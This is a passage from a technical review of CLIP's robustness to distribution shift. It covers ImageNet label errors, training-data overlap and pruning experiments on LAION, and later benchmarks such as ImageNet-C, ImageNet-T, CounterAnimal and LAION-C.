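| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85.82 | 88.43 | 2.61 | 42.96 |
| SigLIP 2 giant, zero-shot | 86.74 | 88.99 | 2.25 | 42.60 |
| EfficientNetV2, supervised | 87.07 | 88.23 | 1.16 | 36.74 |
| EfficientNet-L2, supervised | 89.82 | 90.52 | 0.70 | 36.30 |
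| EVA-02, supervised | 91.33 | 91.38 | 0.05 | 35.58 |

The zero-shot models gain about 1 to 3 points more than the supervised ones. Part of every model's gain arises because an answer now counts if it names any of the correct objects. The last column avoids this problem, and the zero-shot models lead there by 6 to 8 points although they are less accurate overall. This is good evidence that the original labels favour models trained on ImageNet.

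Neither study measured effective robustness, so the effect on it is an inference. On the ImageNetV2 trend used earlier, SigLIP's gain would raise its expected accuracy by about 4.1 points, and EfficientNetV2's gain would raise its own by about 1.7. If nothing else changed, SigLIP would lose about 2.5 points of effective robustness relative to EfficientNetV2. That is a sizeable share of a typical zero-shot lead on ImageNetV2 but tiny compared with CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches.

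A proper calculation would also refit the trend and correct the shifted sets, which have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimated these errors from images where GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant agree. On ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of such images. It disagreed with the given label for 11.2% on ImageNetV2 and 13.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. If the two models are equally reliable on all three sets, at least 436 ImageNetV2 labels and 2,861 ImageNet-Sketch labels are wrong. That assumption is doubtful for sketches, where the models may well share more mistakes. Correcting these labels could restore some of the effective robustness that zero-shot models lose when the reference test is corrected.

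Neither relabelling study includes OpenAI's CLIP. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested its best version on a subset of the validation set with more reliable labels. CLIP's accuracy rose 10 points, from 77.0% on the full set to 87.1% on the subset, while EfficientNetV2's rose 8 points, from 85.6% to 93.4%. But the subset is also easier, because it leaves out images that annotators disagreed about, and CLIP had more room to improve. CLIP's error rate was 44% lower on the subset, and EfficientNetV2's was 54% lower. These scores therefore don't show that label errors hurt OpenAI's model more than a supervised one. The argument for such a difference depends on results from the newer SigLIP models.

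## Did the training data already contain the test images or their styles?

The five shifted test sets were designed to differ from ImageNet, not from the rest of the web. Four of them, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, consist of pictures found online. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of online pictures, so its training data may include some of the test images. Even if it doesn't, it very probably includes other sketches and cartoons, which are rare in ImageNet.

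Sample duplication and domain contamination are separate problems. Sample duplication means the training data contains a test image or a slightly altered copy, so a model could answer correctly by remembering it. Domain contamination means the training data contains other images in the same style as the test set. A model trained on a million sketches may have learned to recognise sketches without memorising any, but testing it on sketches then doesn't measure how it copes with an unfamiliar style.

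### OpenAI's search for duplicates

In 2021, OpenAI checked CLIP's training data for copies of test images and measured how much the overlap mattered. It did this after training the model, because deleting all the copies beforehand would have required knowing every dataset on which anyone might test CLIP.

For each of 35 datasets, OpenAI ran a duplicate detector on the test images, inspected the matches by hand and set a similarity threshold. This split the dataset into overlapping images and clean ones. If o is the overlapping share, the overlap inflates the overall score by

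$$\text{acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} = o\,(\text{acc}_{\text{overlap}} - \text{acc}_{\text{clean}}).$$

Across the 35 datasets, the median overlap with CLIP's training data was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. At 2.2% overlap, CLIP would have to be about 23 points more accurate on the duplicates than on the other images for them to raise its overall accuracy by half a point. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

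Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap with CLIP's training data, at 21.5%. OpenAI had built it from a photo collection that also supplied part of that data. The overlap raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, so CLIP scored about one point higher on the photographs it had trained on than on the rest. The text accompanying those photographs in training often didn't mention the location, so it probably gave CLIP little help in identifying the country.

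ObjectNet had no overlap with CLIP's training data because its photographs were newer, so duplicates can't explain any of CLIP's large lead on it.

The main uncertainty is how many duplicates the detector missed. OpenAI first tried comparing images by CLIP's own embeddings, but this method rated different footballs as nearly identical, and it could rate two copies of a striped or furry picture as dissimilar if different software had resized them. OpenAI then trained a separate ResNet-50 to match pictures with cropped, compressed, recoloured or slightly rotated copies of themselves. This detector was nearly perfect on artificial copies, but OpenAI had no practical way to check its recall across 400 million real images.

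The overlapping images may also be easier or harder than the clean ones for other reasons. In Kinetics-700, a video dataset, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the overlapping part was about 20 points lower. Such a difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from training on duplicates.

Even so, missed duplicates are a poor explanation for CLIP's largest leads. Memorizing a test image can add at most one correct answer, so memorization alone could produce a 35-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch only if at least 35% of the sketches had copies in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1.0% in ImageNet-R, less than 0.3% in ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, and none in ObjectNet.

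OpenAI suggested a broader kind of overlap, in which CLIP might avoid the problem of generalisation by training on data so varied that almost any test looks familiar. Its example was handwritten digits, which resemble almost nothing in CLIP's training data. Zero-shot CLIP classified them less accurately than a very simple model working from raw pixels. A duplicate search can't test for this broader overlap, because two artists' sketches of a banana aren't duplicates.

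### Removing the closest matches

LAION's contents are public, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues could delete images from it and retrain CLIP. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity s of their CLIP embeddings, which tends to be high when the images share both content and style.

CLIP does better on test images that have close matches in its training data. A model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of ImageNet-Sketch images that had a near-copy in LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38. CLIP may have learned the correct labels from these matches. But sketches with close matches may be conventional drawings that are easy to recognise anyway, and only retraining without the matches can show which explanation is right.

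The team took its limit for what counts as too similar from ImageNet. For each test image t, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set:

$$r(t) = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x)$$

They then deleted every LAION image z that was more similar to at least one test image t than t's closest ImageNet image was (s(t, z) > r(t)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test sketch of a banana has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest ImageNet photograph. The rule deletes a copy of the sketch, with a similarity of 0.97 to the original, and another artist's banana, with a similarity of 0.80. It keeps a sketch of a cucumber with a similarity of 0.55, unless that sketch is too close to some other test image.

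The team started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with near-duplicate images removed; training on it gives almost the same accuracy. They added ImageNet's training images, with captions such as "a photo of a banana", so that the closest match allowed for a test image would be equally close in ImageNet and in the pruned data. They then pruned the combined dataset separately for each test set and trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each pruned version.

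| Test set | Test images closer to LAION than to ImageNet (%) | LAION images removed (millions) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 15 | 0.38 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 35 | 0.27 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 97 | 8.34 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ObjectNet | 62 | 0.27 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 87 | 5.74 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 46 | 0.14 | 23.3 | 23.0 |

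The first column confirms that images like those in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are much less unusual in LAION than in ImageNet. Nearly all the sketches have a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. But removing all the closer matches from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and by almost nothing on the other sets.

The model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scores 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. The trend for ordinary ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on the sketches at that ImageNet accuracy, so the pruned model is still about 31 points above the trend. The lead was about 36 points before pruning, so the closest matches account for roughly 15% of it. Pruning caused similar drops when the experiment was repeated without the added ImageNet photographs, from 48.6% to 43.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and from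 72.6% to 68.3% on ImageNet-R.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches help but are not the main reason for CLIP's robustness. One weakness is that they used CLIP embeddings to find the matches. OpenAI had first done the same, before it saw how many resized copies the embeddings missed. A larger CLIP model ranked the test images' similarities to ImageNet in much the same order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, but two CLIP models may well miss the same matches.

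The bigger problem is that the rule made CLIP's single closest match no better than ImageNet's but left many other images just below the limit. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity was within 10% of the limit, about 68 times as many as ImageNet's 131,000.

The team pointed out that the training data still contained sketches of other animals and objects. Removing every sketch would require a classifier to detect them and a decision about borderline cases such as tattoos, and in 2023 the team considered a domain like "sketches" too vague to define fairly.

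### Removing the style itself

A year later, the same group attempted it anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorting the images in LAION-200M by texture. They classed an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and cartoons. A third category, ambiguous, held mixtures and borderline cases, including tattoos with much of the arm or back in view.

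One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team used most of the labels to train two CLIP-based classifiers, one to find natural images and one to find renditions.

They set the classifiers to be very cautious, so that about 98% of the images each accepted in a validation sample were of the right kind. As a result, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that sample. From LAION-200M, they selected 57 million images for LAION-Natural and 16 million for LAION-Rendition, leaving most of the images in neither dataset.

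The classifiers labeled between 8% and 14% of LAION-200M as renditions, depending on how strict the threshold was. The hand labels suggest a higher share, since 4,978 of the 19,000 hand-labeled images, or 26%, were renditions. The classifiers labeled only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set as renditions, and ResNets trained without those images performed about the same as ResNets trained on the full set.

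The test sets also contained images that weren't clearly renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team checked by hand, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. A model that can recognise only photographs can still classify such images correctly, so the team also used the classifiers to make cleaned test sets. The cleaned ImageNet-R keeps 15,847 of the original 30,000 images, and the cleaned ImageNet-Sketch keeps 34,564 of about 50,900.

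They then trained ViT-B/32 models on LAION-Natural, on a random LAION sample of the same size, and on two versions of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images (ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the photographs in DomainNet) and seven sets of renditions (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles).

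| Training set (57 million images) | Natural, standard (%) | Renditions, standard (%) | Natural, cleaned (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 13 million renditions mixed in | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million renditions mixed in | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by almost half on the standard tests and by more than half on the cleaned ones. Accuracy on natural images hardly changes, so the model trained on LAION-Natural isn't worse at recognising objects in general. Adding renditions back restores the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the filter did no other damage.

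Effective robustness follows the same pattern. The team plotted the models' average accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch against their ImageNet accuracy, and did the same for ResNets trained on ImageNet. The models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the ResNets' trend than those trained on ordinary LAION. On the average of ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, all the models trained on LAION images had similar effective robustness, whether or not their training data included renditions.

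Fang and colleagues had already traced CLIP's robustness to its training images, but had not identified which property of them mattered. For renditions, a large part of that robustness can now be explained by the presence of renditions in the training images.

### Why pruning cost so little

Removing the closest matches lowered accuracy on sketches by 5 points, while removing the style roughly halved accuracy on renditions. These results are compatible because the training set still contained many renditions after the closest matches were removed. When the team ran their new classifiers on the version pruned of close matches to all six test sets, they found at least 11 million clear renditions, compared with about 16 million before pruning. This is nearly as many as the 13 million that brought LAION-Natural up to the level of ordinary LAION.

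Those renditions could have helped CLIP only if learning from sketches of one thing helps it recognise sketches of another. For example, a model might learn from sketches of cats how drawings leave out fur and colour, and combine this with what it learned about dogs from photographs to recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

Kempf and colleagues tested this directly, on a much smaller scale. The table adds one model to their earlier results on sketches of 15 DomainNet classes. That model also trained on sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, but only sketches of objects outside DomainNet's 345 classes.

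| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other non-photographic styles | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of objects outside the 345 classes | 36.9 |
| Other styles and sketches, including sketches of the 15 test classes | 44.3 |

The first and last rows differ by about 25 points, and CLIP gains 17 of them without training on any sketches of the test classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains most of the accuracy that remained after LAION was pruned, though they add that other factors could be involved. Their experiment is also consistent with the accuracy lost to pruning, since training on sketches of the test classes added another 7 points.

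*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) leaves CLIP's training data unchanged and tests the model only on combinations of concepts that appear in real benchmarks but never in that data. How often the individual concepts appear in the training data predicts how well CLIP handles the new combinations, so its success on them still depends on that data.

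### Familiar styles that CLIP still fails on

Training CLIP on a style doesn't guarantee that it will recognise other classes of object in that style. Kempf and colleagues tested this with quick doodles, the crudest style in DomainNet. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes, although it had trained on photographs, paintings and sketches of those other classes.

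The first suspected cause was the captions, half of which named the style. A caption such as "a quickdraw of a dog" might lead CLIP to represent doodles separately from other images. Removing the style from all captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%. The network still used somewhat different neurons and connections for doodles than for other styles. CLIP had apparently learned a separate way of recognising doodles, which didn't help it recognise objects it had never seen as doodles.

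Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, that similar training images are not enough. They took CLIP models fine-tuned on several image styles and tested them on another. A test image's similarity to its closest match in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. How well the image matched the text of its correct class before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero for the images that matched their text worst and nearly perfect for those that matched it best.

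This is not very surprising, because a high score for the correct text is almost the same thing as a correct zero-shot answer. The more useful result is that fine-tuning rarely helped the model correctly classify images that CLIP had initially matched poorly to the correct text. Recent fine-tuning methods did no better than older methods on those images, though they did very well on the rest.

### How much of the robustness is an illusion

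*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", where OOD stands for out-of-domain. For renditions, this is partly right. CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch mostly show that a model trained on both photographs and drawings can recognise both, rather than that a model can generalise from photographs to drawings, as they had seemed to show. But CLIP's ability to recognise drawings is real, and it is just as useful for sorting a folder of sketches whatever CLIP learned from.

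Training only on natural images (LAION-Natural) still gave 17.8% accuracy on the cleaned renditions, where random guessing among 200 or more classes would get at most 0.5%. Some of this accuracy may come from non-natural images that the filter missed, since an error rate of even 2% would leave about 1.1 million of them in the training set. But the team also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs evidently helps a model recognize drawings, though much less per image than training on drawings does.

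The word "illusion" fits ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A less well. Removing renditions left effective robustness on these three shifts unchanged on average, and they accounted for 58% of CLIP's combined lead over the ResNet-101 in 2021. Much of that 58% came from ImageNet-A, where the way the images were selected inflates the lead. The small lead on ImageNetV2 nearly disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second reference test. Both objections apply less strongly to ObjectNet, and the natural-only result rules out drawings and cartoons as the source of CLIP's lead there.

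Another kind of domain contamination remains possible. The web has plenty of photographs of household objects on beds and floors, taken from odd angles, and LAION-Natural presumably kept them. Pruning the closest matches to ObjectNet lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but pruning also had little effect on sketches, even though style turned out to matter a great deal there. A proper test would remove all photographs with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, but such photographs are much harder to define than drawings.

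The experiment was also limited in scale, since all the models were small ViT-B/32s and the largest training set was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. On the cleaned tests, the natural-only models were around 0.4 times as accurate as ordinary LAION models on most sets of renditions, and this ratio stayed stable as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The team expects it to hold for larger datasets. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't show whether a much larger network trained on billions of photographs would learn to rely more on shape, as people do when they recognise a drawing.

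The choice of network is less of a concern because Kempf and colleagues got consistent results with a ResNet-50, two kinds of transformer and a different training loss, although their datasets had only about 0.5 to 10 million images. In the LAION experiment, nobody matched the objects shown in LAION-Natural to those in the random sample. If some objects appear online mainly as drawings, the filter removed those objects along with the style. The nearly equal scores on natural images suggest that this effect was small overall.

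Later researchers have largely accepted the finding about renditions and asked how to test CLIP fairly. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) assumes that CLIP has probably seen most existing styles, and argues for harder tests on a wider range of data. It rates datasets by how far they are from ImageNet and finds that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowers accuracy on the more distant ones. This is what one would expect if CLIP learned to recognize those images from similar ones in its original training data, which fine-tuning on ImageNet doesn't replace.

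## Whether the advantage extends to other tests, 2021 to 2026

The first evidence that CLIP's robustness has limits came from OpenAI's own 2021 test on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% right. Logistic regression, a simple model that learns one weight per pixel for each digit, did better.

This comparison shows that a model can be very good at sketches and cartoons and still do badly on a much simpler kind of image. It doesn't measure effective robustness, because only the logistic regression had trained on labelled MNIST digits and the comparison doesn't take either model's ImageNet accuracy into account. Later studies looked for other kinds of images that CLIP handles badly, mostly with tests that allow a direct comparison with ImageNet classifiers.

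### Noise, blur and other computer-made changes

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of digital damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* used it to compare OpenAI's CLIP models with ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same network design. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

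| Network | ImageNet, ordinary (%) | ImageNet, CLIP (%) | ImageNet-C, ordinary (%) | ImageNet-C, CLIP (%) | ImageNet-C, ordinary with random guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 62.3 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 50.8 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.9 |

CLIP is 10 to 16 points less accurate on the damaged images, but it is already 15 to 16 points less accurate on the undamaged ones, because the study matched models by network design rather than by ImageNet accuracy. The deficit on the damaged images is therefore a loss of relative robustness. The study describes CLIP's effective robustness on its computer-made tests as comparable to that of standard models, which is milder than its headline claim that CLIP is not robust to those tests.

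The last column roughly controls for ImageNet accuracy by replacing enough of the ordinary network's answers with random guesses to bring its ImageNet accuracy down to CLIP's. The weakened network still does at least as well as CLIP in all four rows. Random guessing raises effective robustness, which biases this check against CLIP, so CLIP may well be on the trend or slightly above it. But CLIP has no lead on ImageNet-C comparable to its lead on ImageNet-R, where the same check leaves the ordinary ViT-B/32 with 36% and CLIP with 69%.

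CLIP does no better on the study's other computer-made image changes. On Stylized ImageNet, where software repaints photographs in the texture of a painting, CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores 17.2% and the ordinary ViT-B/32 scores 30.6%. This is surprising, because CLIP recognises real paintings so well. On ImageNet-P, which changes a picture slightly from frame to frame, CLIP's answers flip about twice as often as those of ordinary networks.

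CLIP was also more vulnerable to some adversarial attacks. Under one attack that needs only a network's output scores, accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was 41% for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 72% for the ordinary ViT-B/32. This 31-point gap is twice the gap on unaltered photographs.

### Misleading words in the picture

CLIP can read to some extent, so a word written on a picture can change its answer, a weakness that ordinary classifiers barely share. To measure this, the same study made ImageNet-T by printing the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each of the 50,000 validation photographs.

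| Network | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, CLIP (%) | CLIP answers that match the printed word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 22.6 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.7 | 25.3 | 37.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.0 | 45.1 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1 | 45.6 | 25.1 |

The ordinary networks predicted the printed class at most 0.03% of the time. They still lost about 4 to 8 points of accuracy, presumably because the lettering covers part of the object. CLIP lost 18 to 37 points. Its lower ImageNet score can't explain the larger drop, because it had less accuracy to lose.

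A more accurate CLIP model isn't necessarily harder to mislead with printed words. The largest ResNet version in the study was about 11 points more accurate on ImageNet than the smallest, but it gave the printed word as its answer 50% of the time. ViT-B/16 also gave the printed word nearly twice as often as ViT-B/32, perhaps because its smaller patches make lettering easier to read.

*From What to How* (2025) searched for such failures without adding any text, by looking for internal components of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident answers. People then inspected what those components responded to. They found more than 220 failure cases, including writing that was already in the photographs and ambiguous class names such as "crane". CLIP did significantly worse than linear classifiers on both. More descriptive prompts helped, particularly against misleading text, and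 larger vision transformers did better than smaller ones.

### Pose, texture and shape

An average over a whole test set can hide opposite effects. In the breakdown by visual factor described earlier, Tu and colleagues found that, at a given overall accuracy, CLIP did better than ImageNet models on factors such as texture, colour and shape, but worse on pose and on partly visible objects.

The study extends *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* with 25 more CLIP models, trained on subsets of DataComp's pool. Changing the prompts affected accuracy but left the models on the same trend lines. Fine-tuning on ImageNet had mixed effects even on ImageNet's own photographs, improving performance on partly visible objects and unusual patterns but lowering it on texture and on objects that appear unusually large.

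Tu and colleagues also tested whether CLIP relies on shape or texture, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Either object counts as a correct answer, and shape bias is the share of correct answers that name the shape. CLIP models, including those with convolutional image encoders, generally had a higher shape bias than ImageNet models. This might explain their success on sketches, which preserve shape but discard most texture.

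| Model | Zero-shot | Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet | Contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.575 | 0.401 | 0.561 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.448 |

The fine-tuning results count against this explanation. Contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP) preserves nearly all of the shape bias, but in Morelli and colleagues' comparison, ViT-B/16 lost about as much accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R with this method as with standard fine-tuning. The shape bias is also modest, since zero-shot ViT-B/16 chose the texture slightly more often than the shape.

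### CounterAnimal: the same animals on different backgrounds

Most of the natural test sets predate CLIP, and their makers had ImageNet classifiers in mind. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test around CLIP's weaknesses. They collected recent photographs of ImageNet's animal classes from the nature website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones by hand and labelled the backgrounds. They then tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and kept the classes where its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

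The resulting set, CounterAnimal, covers 45 classes. It has 7,174 photographs on the background where this model did best for each class and 5,926 on the background where it did worst. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Every other CLIP model and every ImageNet classifier tested also did worse on the second group. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. In their plots, they use accuracy on the easy backgrounds as the reference, which is a reasonable control.

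They also repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds, and called that set CounterAnimal-I. The table pairs each of four CLIP models with the ImageNet classifier closest to it in accuracy on the easy backgrounds.

| Set and CLIP model | ImageNet classifier | Easy, CLIP / ImageNet (%) | Hard, CLIP / ImageNet (%) | CLIP's lead on hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
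| **CounterAnimal** | | | | |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | VGG-11 | 73.1 / 73.4 | 56.6 / 56.1 | +0.4 |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | ResNet-101 | 82.2 / 81.8 | 66.3 / 68.2 | −1.9 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | 85.4 / 85.0 | 70.3 / 75.0 | −4.7 |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.3 / 89.1 | 79.9 / 81.5 | −1.6 |
| **CounterAnimal-I** | | | | |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | VGG-11 | 73.5 / 73.8 | 56.6 / 46.7 | +9.9 |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | 78.9 / 78.3 | 63.1 / 55.4 | +7.7 |
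| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | ResNet-101 | 81.7 / 82.4 | 67.6 / 59.5 | +8.1 |
| DataComp ViT-L/14 | ConvNeXt-S | 88.9 / 88.9 | 77.1 / 73.9 | +3.2 |

Which kind of model looks more robust depends largely on which kind was used to choose the backgrounds. ImageNet-A has a similar problem, because its images were filtered with a ResNet-50. CounterAnimal therefore doesn't show that CLIP depends more on backgrounds in general. If anything, CLIP's lead on the set chosen with an ImageNet model is larger than its deficit on the set chosen with a CLIP model. The two sets do show that different backgrounds mislead each kind of model, and that CLIP's advantage disappears when the test concentrates on those that mislead CLIP.

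Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using one model with a single prompt. When they used OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead, that model's accuracy gap between easy and hard backgrounds shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They took this to mean that their procedure had mainly overfitted to the prompt.

Backgrounds may not explain all of the remaining difference either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on background clues can't be the only cause for the models it tests. For example, a vulture in a tree may also be further away or partly hidden by a branch. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids some of these problems by placing 33 ImageNet classes on the same range of generated backgrounds, such as water, snow, desert and indoor scenes.

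Larger CLIP models and better-filtered training data reduced the drop, but more data alone did little. For ViT-B/16, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. With DataComp's filtered data, the drop was 16.1 points.

Wang and colleagues also extended the theoretical model in which cows usually stand on grass, where detailed captions helped CLIP rely on the animal. They added μ, the strength of the background signal. For an animal on the wrong background, the average score for the correct class is then proportional to

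$$\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p,$$

where σ² is the variation among animals and p is how often the background matches the class in training. With σ² = 1 and p close to 1, this is 1 when μ is 1, as in the earlier example. At μ = 1.5 it is zero, so accuracy falls to chance, and with a stronger background CLIP does worse than chance. The two theories are compatible. Captions can help, but not enough to overcome a sufficiently prominent and reliable background. In a small experiment with coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning CLIP with its contrastive objective was also no more robust than fine-tuning it as an ordinary classifier.

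### LAION-C and the comparison with people

By 2025, ImageNet-C had become too easy to show differences between the best models, and models trained on web images might already have seen its kinds of damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION and found noisy, blurred and compressed images. They designed six distortions that should be rare even in LAION, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle.

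They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The table compares them with the model with the highest average (a giant vision transformer called EVA), a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and a ResNet-50.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | EVA giant (%) | Fine-tuned CLIP (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
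|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 28.0 |
| Short vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 18.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 20.8 |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 21.2 |
| Patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 22.4 | 7.0 |
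| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 19.9 |

On distorted images, the best models now match or beat people on average. A few years earlier, people were far ahead. Most of the models' lead comes from the checkerboard and distortions that cover the object. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model are close. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that newer versions have since replaced, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%.

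The models don't seem to succeed the way people do. Their mistakes overlap only moderately with human mistakes, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background remains visible. The overlaid patches hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the strength, so often little besides the background is visible.

These results provide almost no evidence about zero-shot CLIP, because the study tested CLIP models only after fine-tuning on ImageNet. They are evidence of progress among large vision models in general. The fine-tuned CLIP models also do not stand out among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A CLIP-trained ConvNeXt scores 87.6% on ImageNet and averages 42.3% on LAION-C, while BEiT-v2, which was trained without LAION's image-text pairs, scores 87.4% on ImageNet and averages 47.7% on LAION-C. The two networks differ in other ways, so this is only a rough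 comparison.

### Whether coverage in web data explains the pattern

Training data coverage may partly explain where CLIP does well. CLIP does poorly on handwritten digits, which it had hardly seen in training, and well on renditions, which are common in LAION. CounterAnimal partly fits this explanation too. Wang and colleagues counted the backgrounds in the 100 LAION-5B images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 animals listed, although many of the counts were very small.

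CLIP's training data explains its results on ImageNet-C much less well. The makers of the zero-shot benchmark suspected that CLIP did badly on images altered by computer because its training data lacked them, but Li and colleagues found examples in LAION. JPEG compression is especially hard to explain this way because compressed pictures are common on the web. It lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 by 27 points and that of the ordinary ResNet-50 by 23, and CLIP also lost more with the other three network designs.

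The comparison makes more sense if CLIP's advantage depends on how much more of a given kind of image it saw than ImageNet classifiers did. Drawings are common on the web and rare in ImageNet, so CLIP has a large lead on them. ImageNet's photographs are already JPEG files, so CLIP has no obvious advantage with compression. This still doesn't explain why CLIP is behind on unusual poses and partly visible objects, which are presumably common on the web.

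Broad coverage in the training data can also do harm. Words in web images often name what the picture shows, so reading them usually helps match an image to its text. CLIP learned to do this from the same kind of varied data that made it better at drawings, but the ability causes errors on ImageNet-T, where the text in the images is misleading.

The evidence on whether the training data covers corruptions is still indirect. Li and colleagues found damaged images in LAION but didn't count them. They also found that ImageNet-C is closer to LAION than LAION-C is, but their distance measurements relied on features from a CLIP model. For renditions, researchers settled much of the question by removing them from the training data and training again. Doing the same with blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images would show whether CLIP owes its performance on ImageNet-C to having seen such images.
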